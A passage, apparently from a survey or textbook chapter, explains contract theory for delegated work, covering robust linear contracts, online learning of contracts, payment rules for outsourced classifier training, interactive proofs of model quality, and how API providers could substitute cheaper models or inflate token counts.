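*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* instead assumes that the principal knows every action, its cost and its expected reward, but not the probabilities of the separate outcomes. A sales manager might know what a month of cold calling brings in on average without knowing how often it leads to a big order. A linear contract again gives the principal the best worst-case payoff.

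This result has a short proof. Under a linear contract, both parties' payoffs depend only on the averages, so the principal earns the same whatever probabilities produce those averages. For any other contract, consider the case in which every action leads to either the worst outcome, worth 0, or the best one. Only two of the payments matter, and two points lie on a straight line, so the contract works like a flat fee plus a share. The share alone would earn her at least as much. (If the contract pays more for the worst outcome than for the best, she would do at least as well by paying nothing.) The best linear contract therefore earns her at least as much as the original contract in this case, and its payoff is the same in every other case.

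In the running example, suppose the principal knows only that routine work yields 4 on average and careful work 6. A share of 1/4 or 1/2 guarantees her 3 on average. The optimal contract, $(0,0,3)$, earns her 3.5 if the table is right. But routine work might instead yield 7 with probability 4/7 and otherwise nothing. The agent then gets $12/7 - 1 = 0.71$ from routine work, which is more than careful work can give him, and she keeps 2.29. The optimal contract's advantage of 0.5 therefore depends on details of the distribution that she does not know.

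### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Carroll's principal guards against an agent who can produce a good deal at no cost, but doing so lowers her payoff if the agent has no hidden actions. In the running example, a share of 58 percent would then earn the principal about 2.5, half a unit less than a share of 50 percent. Most employers would think it strange to give up so much for fear of an action that probably doesn't exist.

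Carroll raises this criticism and answers it by letting the principal know a minimum cost for each level of expected output. If this minimum is convex, a linear contract is still optimal. For instance, if no action in the running example can cost less than an eighth of what it produces, the best share falls slightly, to about 55 percent, and the principal's guarantee rises from 1.07 to 1.38.

The result also holds if the principal believes the agent has at most one action she doesn't know about, provided that action could have any distribution of outcomes. The proof would fail if she could be sure that it closely resembles an action she knows. Allowing for any distribution seems reasonable for open-ended work, where a freelancer may find a shortcut the client never imagined, but much less so for fitting windscreens.

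The model can also be too optimistic. It assumes that the agent gains nothing from an action beyond his pay. If he could steal the whole output, no contract would guarantee the principal anything.

Carroll allows that people who write contracts may not literally maximize a worst case. They may be unable to describe their situation precisely, and so settle for a rule that works tolerably well across many rough descriptions of it. He also warns economists against citing his theorem when they assume linear contracts for convenience in a model where the principal knows every action. The best share in that case is generally different, as it is here.

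An older argument for linear pay comes from *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study an agent who works continuously and can adjust his effort as results come in. The principal may base the agent's pay on the whole history of output, yet the optimal contract is a linear function of the final total. Carroll traces this to the assumption that neither party's attitude to risk changes with wealth, so the best incentive for tomorrow is the same whatever happened today. By comparison, a bonus for reaching a target gives uneven incentives, and the key-pressers in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment slowed down once they had their 2,000 points. Holmström and Milgrom thought that robustness was probably the real reason linear rules are popular, and that their model didn't make this point as well as they would have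 liked.

### Learning what to pay from results

A principal who knows little can also experiment. Suppose she hires a new agent in each of $T$ rounds, offers him any contract she likes and sees only the outcome. Each agent best-responds to his contract, unlike the slow learners discussed earlier. Her regret is the total she loses compared with offering the best fixed contract in every round.

Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, show that for a principal who uses only linear contracts, the best possible regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The reason is that offering a share 0.01 higher than necessary costs her at most 0.01 of the reward, since a higher share never lowers the expected reward. Undershooting can cost her far more, because just below a switching point the agent chooses the less productive action.

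She can therefore try a grid of $K$ evenly spaced shares. One of them lies just above the best share, and using it loses her at most $1/K$ a round if rewards are at most 1. Over $T$ rounds, that adds up to at most $T/K$. She also loses about $\sqrt{KT}$ while finding the best of the $K$ shares with standard methods. The two losses balance at $K = T^{1/3}$, which makes the regret about $T^{2/3}$. With 1,000 rounds, she would try ten shares and lose roughly 0.1 a round, ignoring constants. That loss is reasonable for a large platform, but a client who hires three freelancers a year has too few rounds to learn her best commission this way.

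With general contracts, paying more can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse for the principal. If she adds 0.01 to the middle payment in $(0,0,3)$, the agent switches to routine work and her payoff drops from 3.5 to about 2.5. Moving all the payments a little towards the rewards is still safe, as in the method for breaking ties. Zhu and colleagues show that small deviations from this direction are also safe, so each contract has a narrow cone of others that earn nearly as much. They use these cones to cover the space of contracts, but the number of cones needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

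Their paper gives a lower bound on regret of order $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$ for $m$ outcomes, and later work often repeats it. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found two problems with it. The construction uses one more outcome than the formula counts, and one step of the proof fails when there are more than two outcomes in total. They prove that the correct rate, up to logarithmic factors, is

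$$T^{m/(m+1)} = T^{\,1-1/(m+1)}.$$

With two outcomes, this is the same $T^{2/3}$ as for linear contracts. But, ignoring constants, getting the average loss down to 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds with three outcomes and 100 billion with ten.

To see where the rate comes from, suppose the agent has one action that would earn the principal an extra $\varepsilon$ a round, and takes it only when the payments fall in one small region. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change his choice of action, so only the $m-1$ differences between payments matter, and there are about $(1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ regions to search. Outcomes are noisy, so the principal needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds in each region to detect the extra $\varepsilon$. The search therefore takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{m+1}$ rounds, and she loses about $\varepsilon$ a round until it ends.

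Ai and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this rate. It relies on a weaker version of the rule that a higher share never reduces output. In this version, when the payments change, the outcome probabilities shift, on balance, towards the outcomes whose pay went up. The algorithm searches over combinations of payments and the agent's responses. Nearby combinations earn the principal similar amounts, even where a small change in the payments alone would change the principal's earnings sharply.

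### Learning with fewer unknowns

These lower bounds rely on agents with a huge number of actions, so learning may be easier when the agent has only a few. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2024) gives an algorithm for that case with regret of about $m^n T^{4/5}$ for $n$ actions and $m$ outcomes. The exponent of $T$ no longer depends on the number of outcomes, but the factor $m^n$ is large. With three actions and ten outcomes, the bound exceeds $T$, and so gives the principal no useful guarantee, until $T$ passes $10^{15}$.

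A principal who knows more about the job can do much better. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies agents who either make an effort or don't. The principal knows the outcome probabilities of both actions, and only the agent's cost per unit of effort is hidden from her. The agent's choice then depends on a single number, the difference between his expected pay with and without effort, and she can work out the cheapest contract for each value of it. Her regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ even if the agents' costs vary in the worst possible way, and about $\sqrt T$ if every agent has the same cost. Neither rate depends on the number of outcomes. When all agents have the same cost, she narrows it down by binary search and then pays slightly more than her estimate requires.

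Poiani and colleagues also review results that restrict how effort affects outcomes. If more effort makes good results more likely and has diminishing returns, the regret is at most about $m^{11/21}\, T^{20/21}$. This bound is not exponential in the number of outcomes, but its exponent of $T$ is smaller than the general rate's only when there are more than 20 outcomes. For linear contracts, one algorithm has regret of about $\sqrt{ndT}$ if the agents come in $d$ types and have few actions relative to $T$. Most of the difficulty with linear contracts is due to noise, since the principal's regret would grow only like $\log\log T$ if she could see her expected payoff from each share instead of one random outcome.

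Sometimes the principal can gather detailed data before she commits. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, gives the example of a music platform that runs a pilot with a sample of musicians and can work out what it would have earned from them at any royalty rate. The platform then adopts the rate that would have earned the most. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rate with probability $1-\delta$, it needs a sample of order

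$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

however many actions and outcomes there are. Up to a constant, this is no more than it would need to estimate the profit from one fixed rate. The constant in the proof is large, though. For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula asks for about three million musicians, but Høgsgaard made no attempt to reduce it.

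## Paying for a trained classifier

A client who buys a single model can't try out contracts over several rounds. In machine learning, though, she often knows roughly how effort affects results, because researchers have measured how accuracy grows with the amount of training data. *Delegated Classification* uses this knowledge to design a contract. Its example is a hospital that wants a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to decide which patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. The hospital pays a provider to gather and label past cases and train the classifier on them. The provider can save money by labelling only some of the cases, buying cheap labels or leaving errors in the data, and the hospital can't tell from the finished classifier that he did.

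The provider's action is the number of training examples he pays for. (He could also put less care into each label. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies that problem.) The client holds back $m$ labelled cases that the provider never sees, and the outcome is the number of these that the provider's classifier gets right. The probabilities of the outcomes come from the learning curve, which gives the average accuracy for each amount of data. The outcome is random because the provider may happen to collect an uninformative training set and the client may happen to pick easy or hard test cases. In the paper's data, most of the randomness comes from the test cases, so it is a good approximation to assume that a classifier with 80 percent accuracy gets each test case right with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

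If the client trained the classifier herself, she would spend her whole budget on data, since more data normally means higher accuracy. A provider who receives the same budget as a flat fee will instead buy as little data as he can. As the leader in a Stackelberg game, the client sets the payment rule first, and the provider then chooses the response that is best for him. The accuracy she gets therefore depends on that rule as well as on her budget.

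In this model the client wants the highest accuracy she can get within a fixed budget, and money left over is worth nothing to her. She cares about the largest payment she might have to make, not the average one. For each training-set size, she therefore finds the min-budget contract, which gets the agent to choose that size with the lowest maximum payment. She then picks the size that gives the most accurate classifier among those whose contracts fit her budget.

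### Two training-set sizes

Suppose the provider can use a small training set at cost $c_1$ or a large one at cost $c_2$. Let $q_{1j}$ and $q_{2j}$ be the chances of $j$ correct answers with each. He chooses the large set if

$$\sum_j (q_{2j} - q_{1j})\,t_j \geq c_2 - c_1,$$

and no payment may exceed the budget $B$. The client gets the most incentive out of $B$ by paying all of it for every score that is likelier with the large set and nothing for any other score. The left side is then $B$ times the sum of the positive differences $q_{2j} - q_{1j}$. This sum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV for short. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no score in common. The smallest sufficient budget is therefore

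$$B = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\text{TV}}.$$

Suppose the small set costs nothing and gives an accuracy of 0.7, while the large set costs 2 and gives an accuracy of 0.8. The client tests the classifier on 10 cases.

| Correct answers | 6 or fewer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set | 0.350 | 0.267 | 0.233 | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| Large set | 0.121 | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.268 | 0.107 |

Scores of 8, 9 and 10 are more likely with the large set. The three differences in probability add up to 0.295, so the client pays $2/0.295 \approx 6.8$ if the classifier gets at least 8 answers right, and nothing otherwise. This is a threshold contract. MLRP guarantees this form with two actions because it makes the likelihood ratio rise with the score, so the ratio passes 1 only once.

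If the provider uses the large set, he earns the 6.8 with probability 0.678. His expected payment is 4.6, and he keeps 2.6 after paying for the data. A client who trained the classifier herself would get the same accuracy for 2.

Other rules need a bigger budget. A payment proportional to the score would have to reach 20 for a perfect score, because the larger set adds only one correct answer in ten. The min-pay contract pays 25.3 for a perfect score and nothing otherwise. It costs the client only 2.7 on average, so she would prefer it if she could keep what she didn't spend. But she would need to have 25.3 available, and the provider would go unpaid nine times out of ten.

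With 100 test cases, the client can tell the two training sets apart much better.

| Test cases | Score needed | TV | Payment $B$ | Average payment | Provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.295 | 6.78 | 4.60 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 76 | 0.755 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 0.30 |

This min-pay contract is far more extreme than the one that paid 200 for a letter of thanks. It would pay almost 10 billion for 100 correct answers out of 100, which happens about twice in 10 billion tries.

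A longer test therefore saves the client money, but each test case needs a reliable label. With thousands of labelled cases, she could train a classifier herself. She could also start with a quick check and commit in advance to when she will pay for a closer one, as in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026).

### The contract as a statistical test

Suppose a statistician sees the score and has to say which training set produced it. She can make two mistakes: crediting a small set with being large, or taking a large set for a small one. A contract with maximum payment $B$ corresponds to a test that says "large" with probability $\psi_j = t_j/B$ after a score of $j$. The chances of the two mistakes add up to

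$$\sum_j q_{1j}\,\psi_j + \sum_j q_{2j}\,(1-\psi_j) = 1 - \sum_j (q_{2j}-q_{1j})\,\psi_j.$$

The provider chooses the large set exactly when this sum is at most $1 - (c_2 - c_1)/B$. A test that makes fewer mistakes meets this condition with a smaller budget, so the min-budget contract corresponds to the test with the fewest mistakes.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson identified that test in the 1930s. Under the version of their lemma used here, no test can bring the sum of the two error rates below $1 - \text{TV}$, and choosing "large" whenever the large set is the more likely source achieves this minimum. *Delegated Classification* proves that the two results are equivalent and derives the lemma from the contract. In the example, a provider with the small set gets paid 38 percent of the time, and one with the large set goes unpaid 32 percent of the time. The sum is 0.705, or $1 - 0.295$.

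The two mistakes count equally, though scientists don't usually run tests this way. A client who followed the common rule of at most 5 percent false positives would have to require a perfect score, because a provider with the small set gets 9 or more right about 15 percent of the time. That would raise the budget she needs from 6.8 to 25.3. The smaller budget is enough even though a lazy provider gets paid more than a third of the time, because his choice depends on how much the larger training set raises his chance of being paid.

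### Many training-set sizes

With many possible sizes, the client can still find the min-budget contract by solving a linear program for each size. The contract may no longer be all-or-nothing, though. *Delegated Classification* gives a small example with three training sets and three outcomes, and MLRP holds in it:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
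| Medium set | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Large set | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1 |

The client wants the provider to use the large set. If she considers only the medium set as an alternative, the formula gives a payment of 2.2 for a good result and nothing otherwise, but the provider then prefers the small set. If she considers only the small set, the formula gives a payment of 2.5 for a fair or good result, and he then prefers the medium set. The min-budget contract has to deter both, and pays 1.92 for a fair result and 2.58 for a good one. The cheapest threshold contract that gets him to choose the large set pays 2.75 for a fair or good result.

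The procedure that fails here is a fast algorithm from the paper. It applies the two-action formula to the target size and each alternative in turn, and stops if the provider would choose the target under the resulting contract. Any contract it finds is optimal, because every other contract for the target must also deter that one alternative, which requires at least as large a budget. If the algorithm finds no contract, the client solves the linear program, which takes about a thousand times as long but still only a fraction of a second.

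Requiring a single fixed payment makes the problem harder in general. The paper proves that finding the best all-or-nothing contract is NP-hard by a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set so that every clause is true. Each variable becomes an outcome, and paying for the outcome corresponds to setting the variable to true. Each clause becomes an alternative action, which the client can deter within a certain budget only if the clause is true. Finding the best all-or-nothing contract therefore also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

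When the target is the largest set, adding a second condition to MLRP avoids these difficulties. It concerns the lowest score that is at least as likely with the largest set as with the next smaller one. A provider's chance of reaching that score must rise with his spending at a decreasing rate. Then, if he doesn't gain by moving to the next smaller set, he doesn't gain by moving to an even smaller one. The contract therefore only has to deter the next smaller set, and the threshold contract that does this is optimal.

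In the example above, the chance of a good result rises by 0.1 for the first 0.45 the provider spends and by 0.25 for the next 0.55, so the condition fails. If the medium set cost 0.25 instead, the condition would hold, and the client would simply pay 3 for a good result.

Standard learning curves, in which the error falls as a power of the number of examples, meet the condition once the training sets are large enough. With smaller sets, the curves can fail it, because the first few examples barely change the chance of a high score.

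### What real learning curves look like

*Delegated Classification* tests the theory on LCDB, a public database of learning curves, with training sets of 16 to about 33,000 examples at a cost of 1 each. The main results cover eight learning methods that classify images of handwritten digits, with 10 test examples available to the client. The min-budget contract was a threshold contract in 92.6 percent of cases, and the fast algorithm found the solution in 87.4 percent. Restricting the client to threshold contracts raised the budget by about a quarter of one percent on average. These figures come from one easy, well-studied dataset, so results on other tasks may be less favorable.

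The experiments also show that two equally accurate methods can cost a client the same if she trains the classifier herself but require different budgets if she delegates. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and a simple neural network both reach about 74 percent accuracy with 362 examples and about 94 percent with 23,170. A client who trained the classifier herself would pay the same for either method at both points. If she delegates, the trees need a budget about 100 lower than the network's at the first point and about 100,000 higher at the second. The budget depends on how easily a test can distinguish the target amount of data from smaller amounts, which can differ between methods even when their accuracy at the target is equal.

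So far the client has known the whole learning curve, but in practice she may have only a small pilot dataset. She can train classifiers on parts of it, fit a curve to their accuracies and extend the curve to larger training sets. In the experiments, she did best by training once at each size, up to the largest size her data allowed, instead of training many times at small sizes. With 190 examples of her own and a fixed budget, delegation got her a classifier trained on about 30 times as many. With 1,000 examples the factor was about 10, which still meant a larger training set than in the 190-example case.

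Extending a curve like this assumes that accuracy will keep rising as the data grows, with diminishing gains. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) rebuilt the database with more closely spaced training-set sizes and found that about 14 percent of the curves significantly broke this pattern, almost twice the earlier estimate. The share was 1.5 percent for decision trees and 28 percent for neural networks, although rescaling the inputs fixed most of the neural-network cases. When a power law was fitted, typical squared errors were more than ten times as large for the curves that broke this pattern as for the rest.

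In about 7 percent of the curves, accuracy gets worse at some point and never recovers. If the client's pilot ends before that drop, she will overestimate the accuracy she can get from the large training set.

### When the client expects too much

Suppose that in the two-size example the client believes the large set gives an accuracy of 0.85, when it actually gives 0.8. With 10 test cases she still asks for 8 correct answers. She thinks a provider with the large set would manage this 82 percent of the time, which makes TV 0.437, so she offers only 4.6. His true chance with the large set is 68 percent. The large set would leave him with 1.1 after costs and the small one with 1.75, so he uses the small one, and the client gets 70 percent accuracy instead of the 85 percent she expected.

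A far smaller error would have had the same effect. If she believed the accuracy was 0.801, she would offer 0.07 less than the 6.78 she needs, and the provider would again use the small set. The min-budget contract leaves him indifferent between the two sets, and he chooses the large one only because of the canonical tie-breaking rule, so any overestimate of the accuracy would make him choose the small one.

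A longer test doesn't remove the problem. With 100 cases, a client who expects 0.85 asks for 79 correct answers instead of 76 and offers 2.15. The large set then raises the provider's expected payment by 1.34, which doesn't cover its cost of 2.

The experiments in *Delegated Classification* showed the same asymmetry. The client lost accuracy gradually when she underestimated the curve, but even a slight overestimate, which the paper describes as setting the bar too high, made accuracy collapse because the provider used the smallest training set available.

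The drop is probably so large because the chance of passing a demanding test hardly rises with the first examples and then climbs steeply. The provider's payoff then peaks at the smallest training set and again at the size the client wants, much as in the bridge example, where the first bit of effort achieved almost nothing. If the client sets the payment so that the second peak only just matches the first, a small error makes the smallest set the better choice for the provider.

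As a precaution, the client can pay more than the formula gives. In the 10-case example, paying 10 percent more would protect her as long as the true accuracy is at least 0.791. To make up for expecting 0.85, she would have to pay 48 percent more. A client who has already committed her whole budget cannot pay more and should aim for a smaller training set, which is easier to induce.

Pessimism also hurts the client when there are few sizes to choose from. If she expected an accuracy of 0.75 from the large set, she would think it required a payment of 14 and, with a budget of 7, would give up on it, although 6.8 was enough. With many sizes she would only aim a little lower than necessary, which is probably why the losses in the experiments were gradual. A client who buys many models can also correct her estimate as she goes. Poiani and colleagues use outsourced classifier training as the example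 for their learning algorithm.

### Linear contracts for data collection

Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study nearly the same problem but let the client keep what she doesn't spend. With $n$ examples, the average accuracy is

$$1 - \theta - \frac{d}{n^p},$$

where $\theta$ is the error that remains even with unlimited data, $d$ reflects how complex the model is, and $p$ is how fast the rest of the error shrinks. The client's payoff is the accuracy minus $\beta$ times the payment, so $\beta$ expresses how much she values money compared with accuracy. They prove that a suitable linear contract earns her at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what she would get if she could observe the provider's work and knew $\theta$.

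The principal needs only one test case for this, because only the average accuracy matters under a linear contract, and a single test case gives a very noisy but unbiased estimate of it.

For instance, let $\beta$ and $p$ both be 1, $\theta = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, and let each example cost the provider 0.00001. If the client could see his work, she would ask for 1,000 examples. The accuracy would be 0.89, the data would cost 0.01 and she would keep 0.88. The linear contract pays 1/4 if the classifier gets its one test case right and nothing otherwise. The provider then collects 500 examples, which give an accuracy of 0.88. The client pays 0.22 on average and keeps 0.66, three quarters of what she would keep if she could see his work.

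The guarantee holds, but the client pays 0.22 for data that cost the provider 0.005. A share of about 3 percent would earn her 0.82, but to find that share she would need to know the cost of an example and the constants $\theta$ and $d$. The share of a quarter depends only on $\beta$ and $p$, and the guarantee holds even if she doesn't know $\theta$, as long as examples are cheap enough and $\theta$ isn't too large.

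The two papers' contracts therefore suit clients who know different amounts about the learning curve. A threshold contract works well when the client knows the curve and badly when she overestimates it. Under a linear contract, the amount of data the provider collects doesn't depend on $\theta$, because raising or lowering the whole curve changes his pay but not how much another example adds to it. There is also no threshold that he might give up trying to reach.

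This advantage comes partly from letting the provider adjust the amount of data continuously. If he has only the two training sets from the earlier example, a client who expects 0.85 will set the top payment of her linear contract at 13.3 instead of 20. Using the large set then raises his payment by only 1.33, so he again uses the small one.

### When only the provider knows how hard the task is

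The client often doesn't know what accuracy is possible. A score of 78 percent is excellent if the diagnosis is hard to predict from the records, but suggests that the provider hardly tried if it is easy. The provider usually learns how hard it is while collecting the data. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, adverse selection, and set aside the noise in the test.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.1 if the task is easy and 0.2 if it is hard, with $d = 10$ and $p = 1$ as before. The client would like 500 examples in either case, which means an accuracy of 0.88 on the easy task and 0.78 on the hard one. If she pays the cost of 500 examples for either accuracy, a provider with the easy task will deliver 0.78, because he needs only 83 examples to reach it and keeps the money for the other 417. To get 0.88 from him, she must pay the cost of 500 examples plus a profit equal to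 the cost of 417. Economists call this profit an information rent.

She can reduce the rent by asking for lower accuracy on the hard task. If she asks for 0.76, a provider with the hard task needs 250 examples. A provider who has the easy task and pretends it is hard needs 71, so his rent falls from the cost of 417 examples to the cost of 179. The best contract balances this saving against the accuracy she gives up on hard tasks. On the easy task, she still asks for as much data as she would if she could see everything.

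Ignoring the noise in the test is reasonable if the test is long enough. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the client comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff with on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ test cases, where $d$ is the model's complexity. The number of examples needed to train a model to a similar precision grows in proportion to $d$. A client can therefore have enough data to test a complex model well but far too little to train it.

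### Asking for proof of quality

A contract makes good work profitable for the provider, but it doesn't prove that any particular classifier is good. Computer scientists have a different approach, in which the provider must convince the client that his classifier is nearly as good as possible. They assume he may lie in any way, so the method doesn't depend on his costs or his rationality.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) explain in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that checking the provider's computation isn't enough. Cryptographic methods can prove that he ran the agreed training program, but he may have run it on poor data, and even an honest run on good data can produce a bad model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore ask for proof that the model's error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error that any model in a given class achieves.

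If some model in the class is almost perfect, the client only has to test the classifier on a modest number of cases and reject it if it makes too many mistakes. Otherwise she faces the same question as before. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who wants a million dollars for a model with 80 percent accuracy. Whether the model is worth buying depends on how well other models could do, which the buyer can't learn by testing this one.

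The provider can sometimes help the client by proving that no model in the class does much better than his. In the simplest class, a model labels every case below some cutoff "no" and every case above it "yes". Suppose he points to a group of low cases, 10 percent of the total, whose correct label is "yes", and a group of higher cases, also 10 percent, whose correct label is "no". A model that gets any of the first group right gets the whole second group wrong, so every model in the class has an error of at least 10 percent. The client can check both groups with a few random samples, so she doesn't have to trust him.

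Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models with $d$ separate cutoffs. Learning such a model takes a number of samples proportional to $d$, while checking the provider's proof takes only about $\sqrt d$. If $d$ is 10,000, the client needs on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the effect of the required precision. The check guarantees that the model's error is at most about twice the lowest possible error, which is weaker than guaranteeing an error within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest.

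They also construct a class for which checking takes about as many samples as learning. Shafer reports a later result that no class allows checking with fewer than about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so the saving can never be much larger than in the example with cutoffs. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for several further classes of yes-or-no functions. None of these results yet gives a hospital a practical way to check a large neural network.

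A client can do much better with two competing providers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) has two rivals argue over which of two models is better, and assumes that at least one rival is honest. Both report the models' outputs and the correct answers on cases the client has chosen. If their reports differ, she looks up one disputed item herself and from then on believes whoever was right about it. She therefore needs to check at most one answer.

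With a more elaborate protocol, the client can choose correctly even between two models that are both almost perfect, where ordinary testing would take an enormous number of cases. It can require exponential work from the providers if they know nothing special about the models. It also compares only the models offered, so the client can't use it to find out that both are bad.

A client can use proofs and contracts together. If she had a proof that no available model has an error below 20 percent, she would know where to set her threshold and wouldn't expect too much. But she would still need a payment rule to make the provider collect more data.

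### When the test is not the whole goal

All these contracts and proofs assume the client's goal is accuracy on a sample of cases. A hospital also wants a classifier that works on patients unlike those in its records, treats groups of patients fairly and fails in ways its doctors can recognize. Paying for accuracy on the sample might make the classifier worse in these respects.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this problem in 1991 with an agent who divides his effort between several tasks. If working on one task makes it harder for him to work on another, a bonus for the first reduces his effort on the second. Their best-known example is paying teachers for their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the principal can't measure an important task at all, a flat wage may be better than any bonus, provided the agent doesn't mind doing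 a certain amount of work and divides his time sensibly when no task earns him more than another.

Suppose the provider can collect the larger training set either by taking cases that closely resemble those in the client's test or by gathering more varied cases from many hospitals.

| | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy on unfamiliar patients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 |
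| Large set, similar cases | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Large set, varied cases | 0.78 | 0.75 | 2 |

The client cares about both groups of patients equally, so she prefers the varied cases. But the similar cases cost the provider less, and a classifier trained on them is more likely to reach any given test score. So no contract that pays at least as much for a better score can make him choose the varied cases. If she pays 6.8 for 8 correct answers out of 10, he uses similar cases, and the classifier does worse on unfamiliar patients than one trained on the small set.

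The most direct remedy is a better test. If half of the test cases come from unfamiliar patients, classifiers trained on the three training sets have average accuracies of 0.675, 0.70 and 0.765. If the client then pays 7.9 for at least 8 correct answers out of 10, the provider chooses the varied training set. The client needs labelled cases from other hospitals for this test, and it can only cover failures she thinks of before writing the contract.

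Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the job, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. The hospital could, for example, pay its own staff a salary to choose and label the cases and hire the provider only to train the classifier. The provider could then no longer choose cases that suit the test, but the hospital would lose his help with the data, which may be why it hired him.

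A flat fee is the least promising remedy here. It removes any reason to favor the test over other goals, and it might work for a researcher who takes pride in a good model, but a provider who cares only about profit would use the small set. In the example, the small set gives better results for unfamiliar patients than the large set of similar cases, but slightly worse results on average over all patients, 0.675 compared with 0.70.

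## Paying for the output of AI models

Most clients pay a provider to run a model and answer their requests, rather than buying a trained model themselves. The provider's hidden action is his choice of model. He can sell access to a large model and pass some requests to a smaller one, or to a compressed copy that costs less to run. Answers vary from one run to the next even when the model is the same, so a poor answer is weak evidence that he switched. A subscription or a price per token doesn't depend on how good the answers are, so a provider who cares only about profit will use the cheapest model he can without his clients noticing.

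A price per token creates a second problem, because the provider also does the counting.

### What providers have done and what they could do

The best evidence of actual substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that claim to give access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found the services' addresses in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and 11 failed. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The fingerprints suggest that a different model was answering, but they don't prove it or show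 intent to deceive.

The evidence on better-known providers is weaker. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares samples of a service's answers with samples from a reference copy of the model, but a difference between the two need not mean that the provider switched models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that the same model can give noticeably different results at a reputable provider because of the provider's software. They sent 100 requests to several services with randomness switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

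Cai and colleagues mainly study how well a provider could hide a model substitution, using substitutions they made themselves. Programs trained to recognize a model's style could not tell compressed models from the originals, and were right about half the time. When only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, a statistical test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

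The evidence on billing likewise concerns what providers could do. Reasoning models write long hidden notes before they answer, and the client pays for these too. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every visible one in four OpenAI models. A provider could overstate this number or pad the notes, and the client would find it hard to detect. When Sun and colleagues tried to predict the length of another model's notes, less than a third of their estimates were within 25 percent of the true length. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports that one benchmark run with OpenAI's o3 cost 66,772 dollars, more than 60 percent of it for hidden tokens. Overstating those tokens by 30 percent could have added about 12,000 dollars.

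A provider can misreport the number of tokens even in visible text, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) shows that a provider can profit from this even if it has to publish the probability of each token, which rules out implausible divisions. Finding the longest plausible division is NP-hard, but a simple method produced overcharges of up to 11.2 percent for a small Llama model when the settings allowed very unlikely tokens. With stricter settings, the figure fell to 1.8 or 0.28 percent.

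Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that when the price of a text is the sum of its tokens' prices, the only way to remove the provider's incentive to misreport how the text was divided into tokens is to price each token at the sum of its characters' prices. But a price per character doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so it gives the provider no reason to use the better model.

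### When the client doesn't know the costs

A client who wants the better model can pay for good answers. She can use public benchmarks to measure how often each available model does well, but she usually doesn't know what the models cost to run. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) look for payments that work whatever the costs are, as long as the best model costs at most $b$ more than the cheapest.

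Suppose a client needs short programs, which either pass a test or fail it, and the provider can use any of three models:

| Model | Chance of passing | Cost per program (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.4 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 3 |
| Large | 0.6 | 10 |

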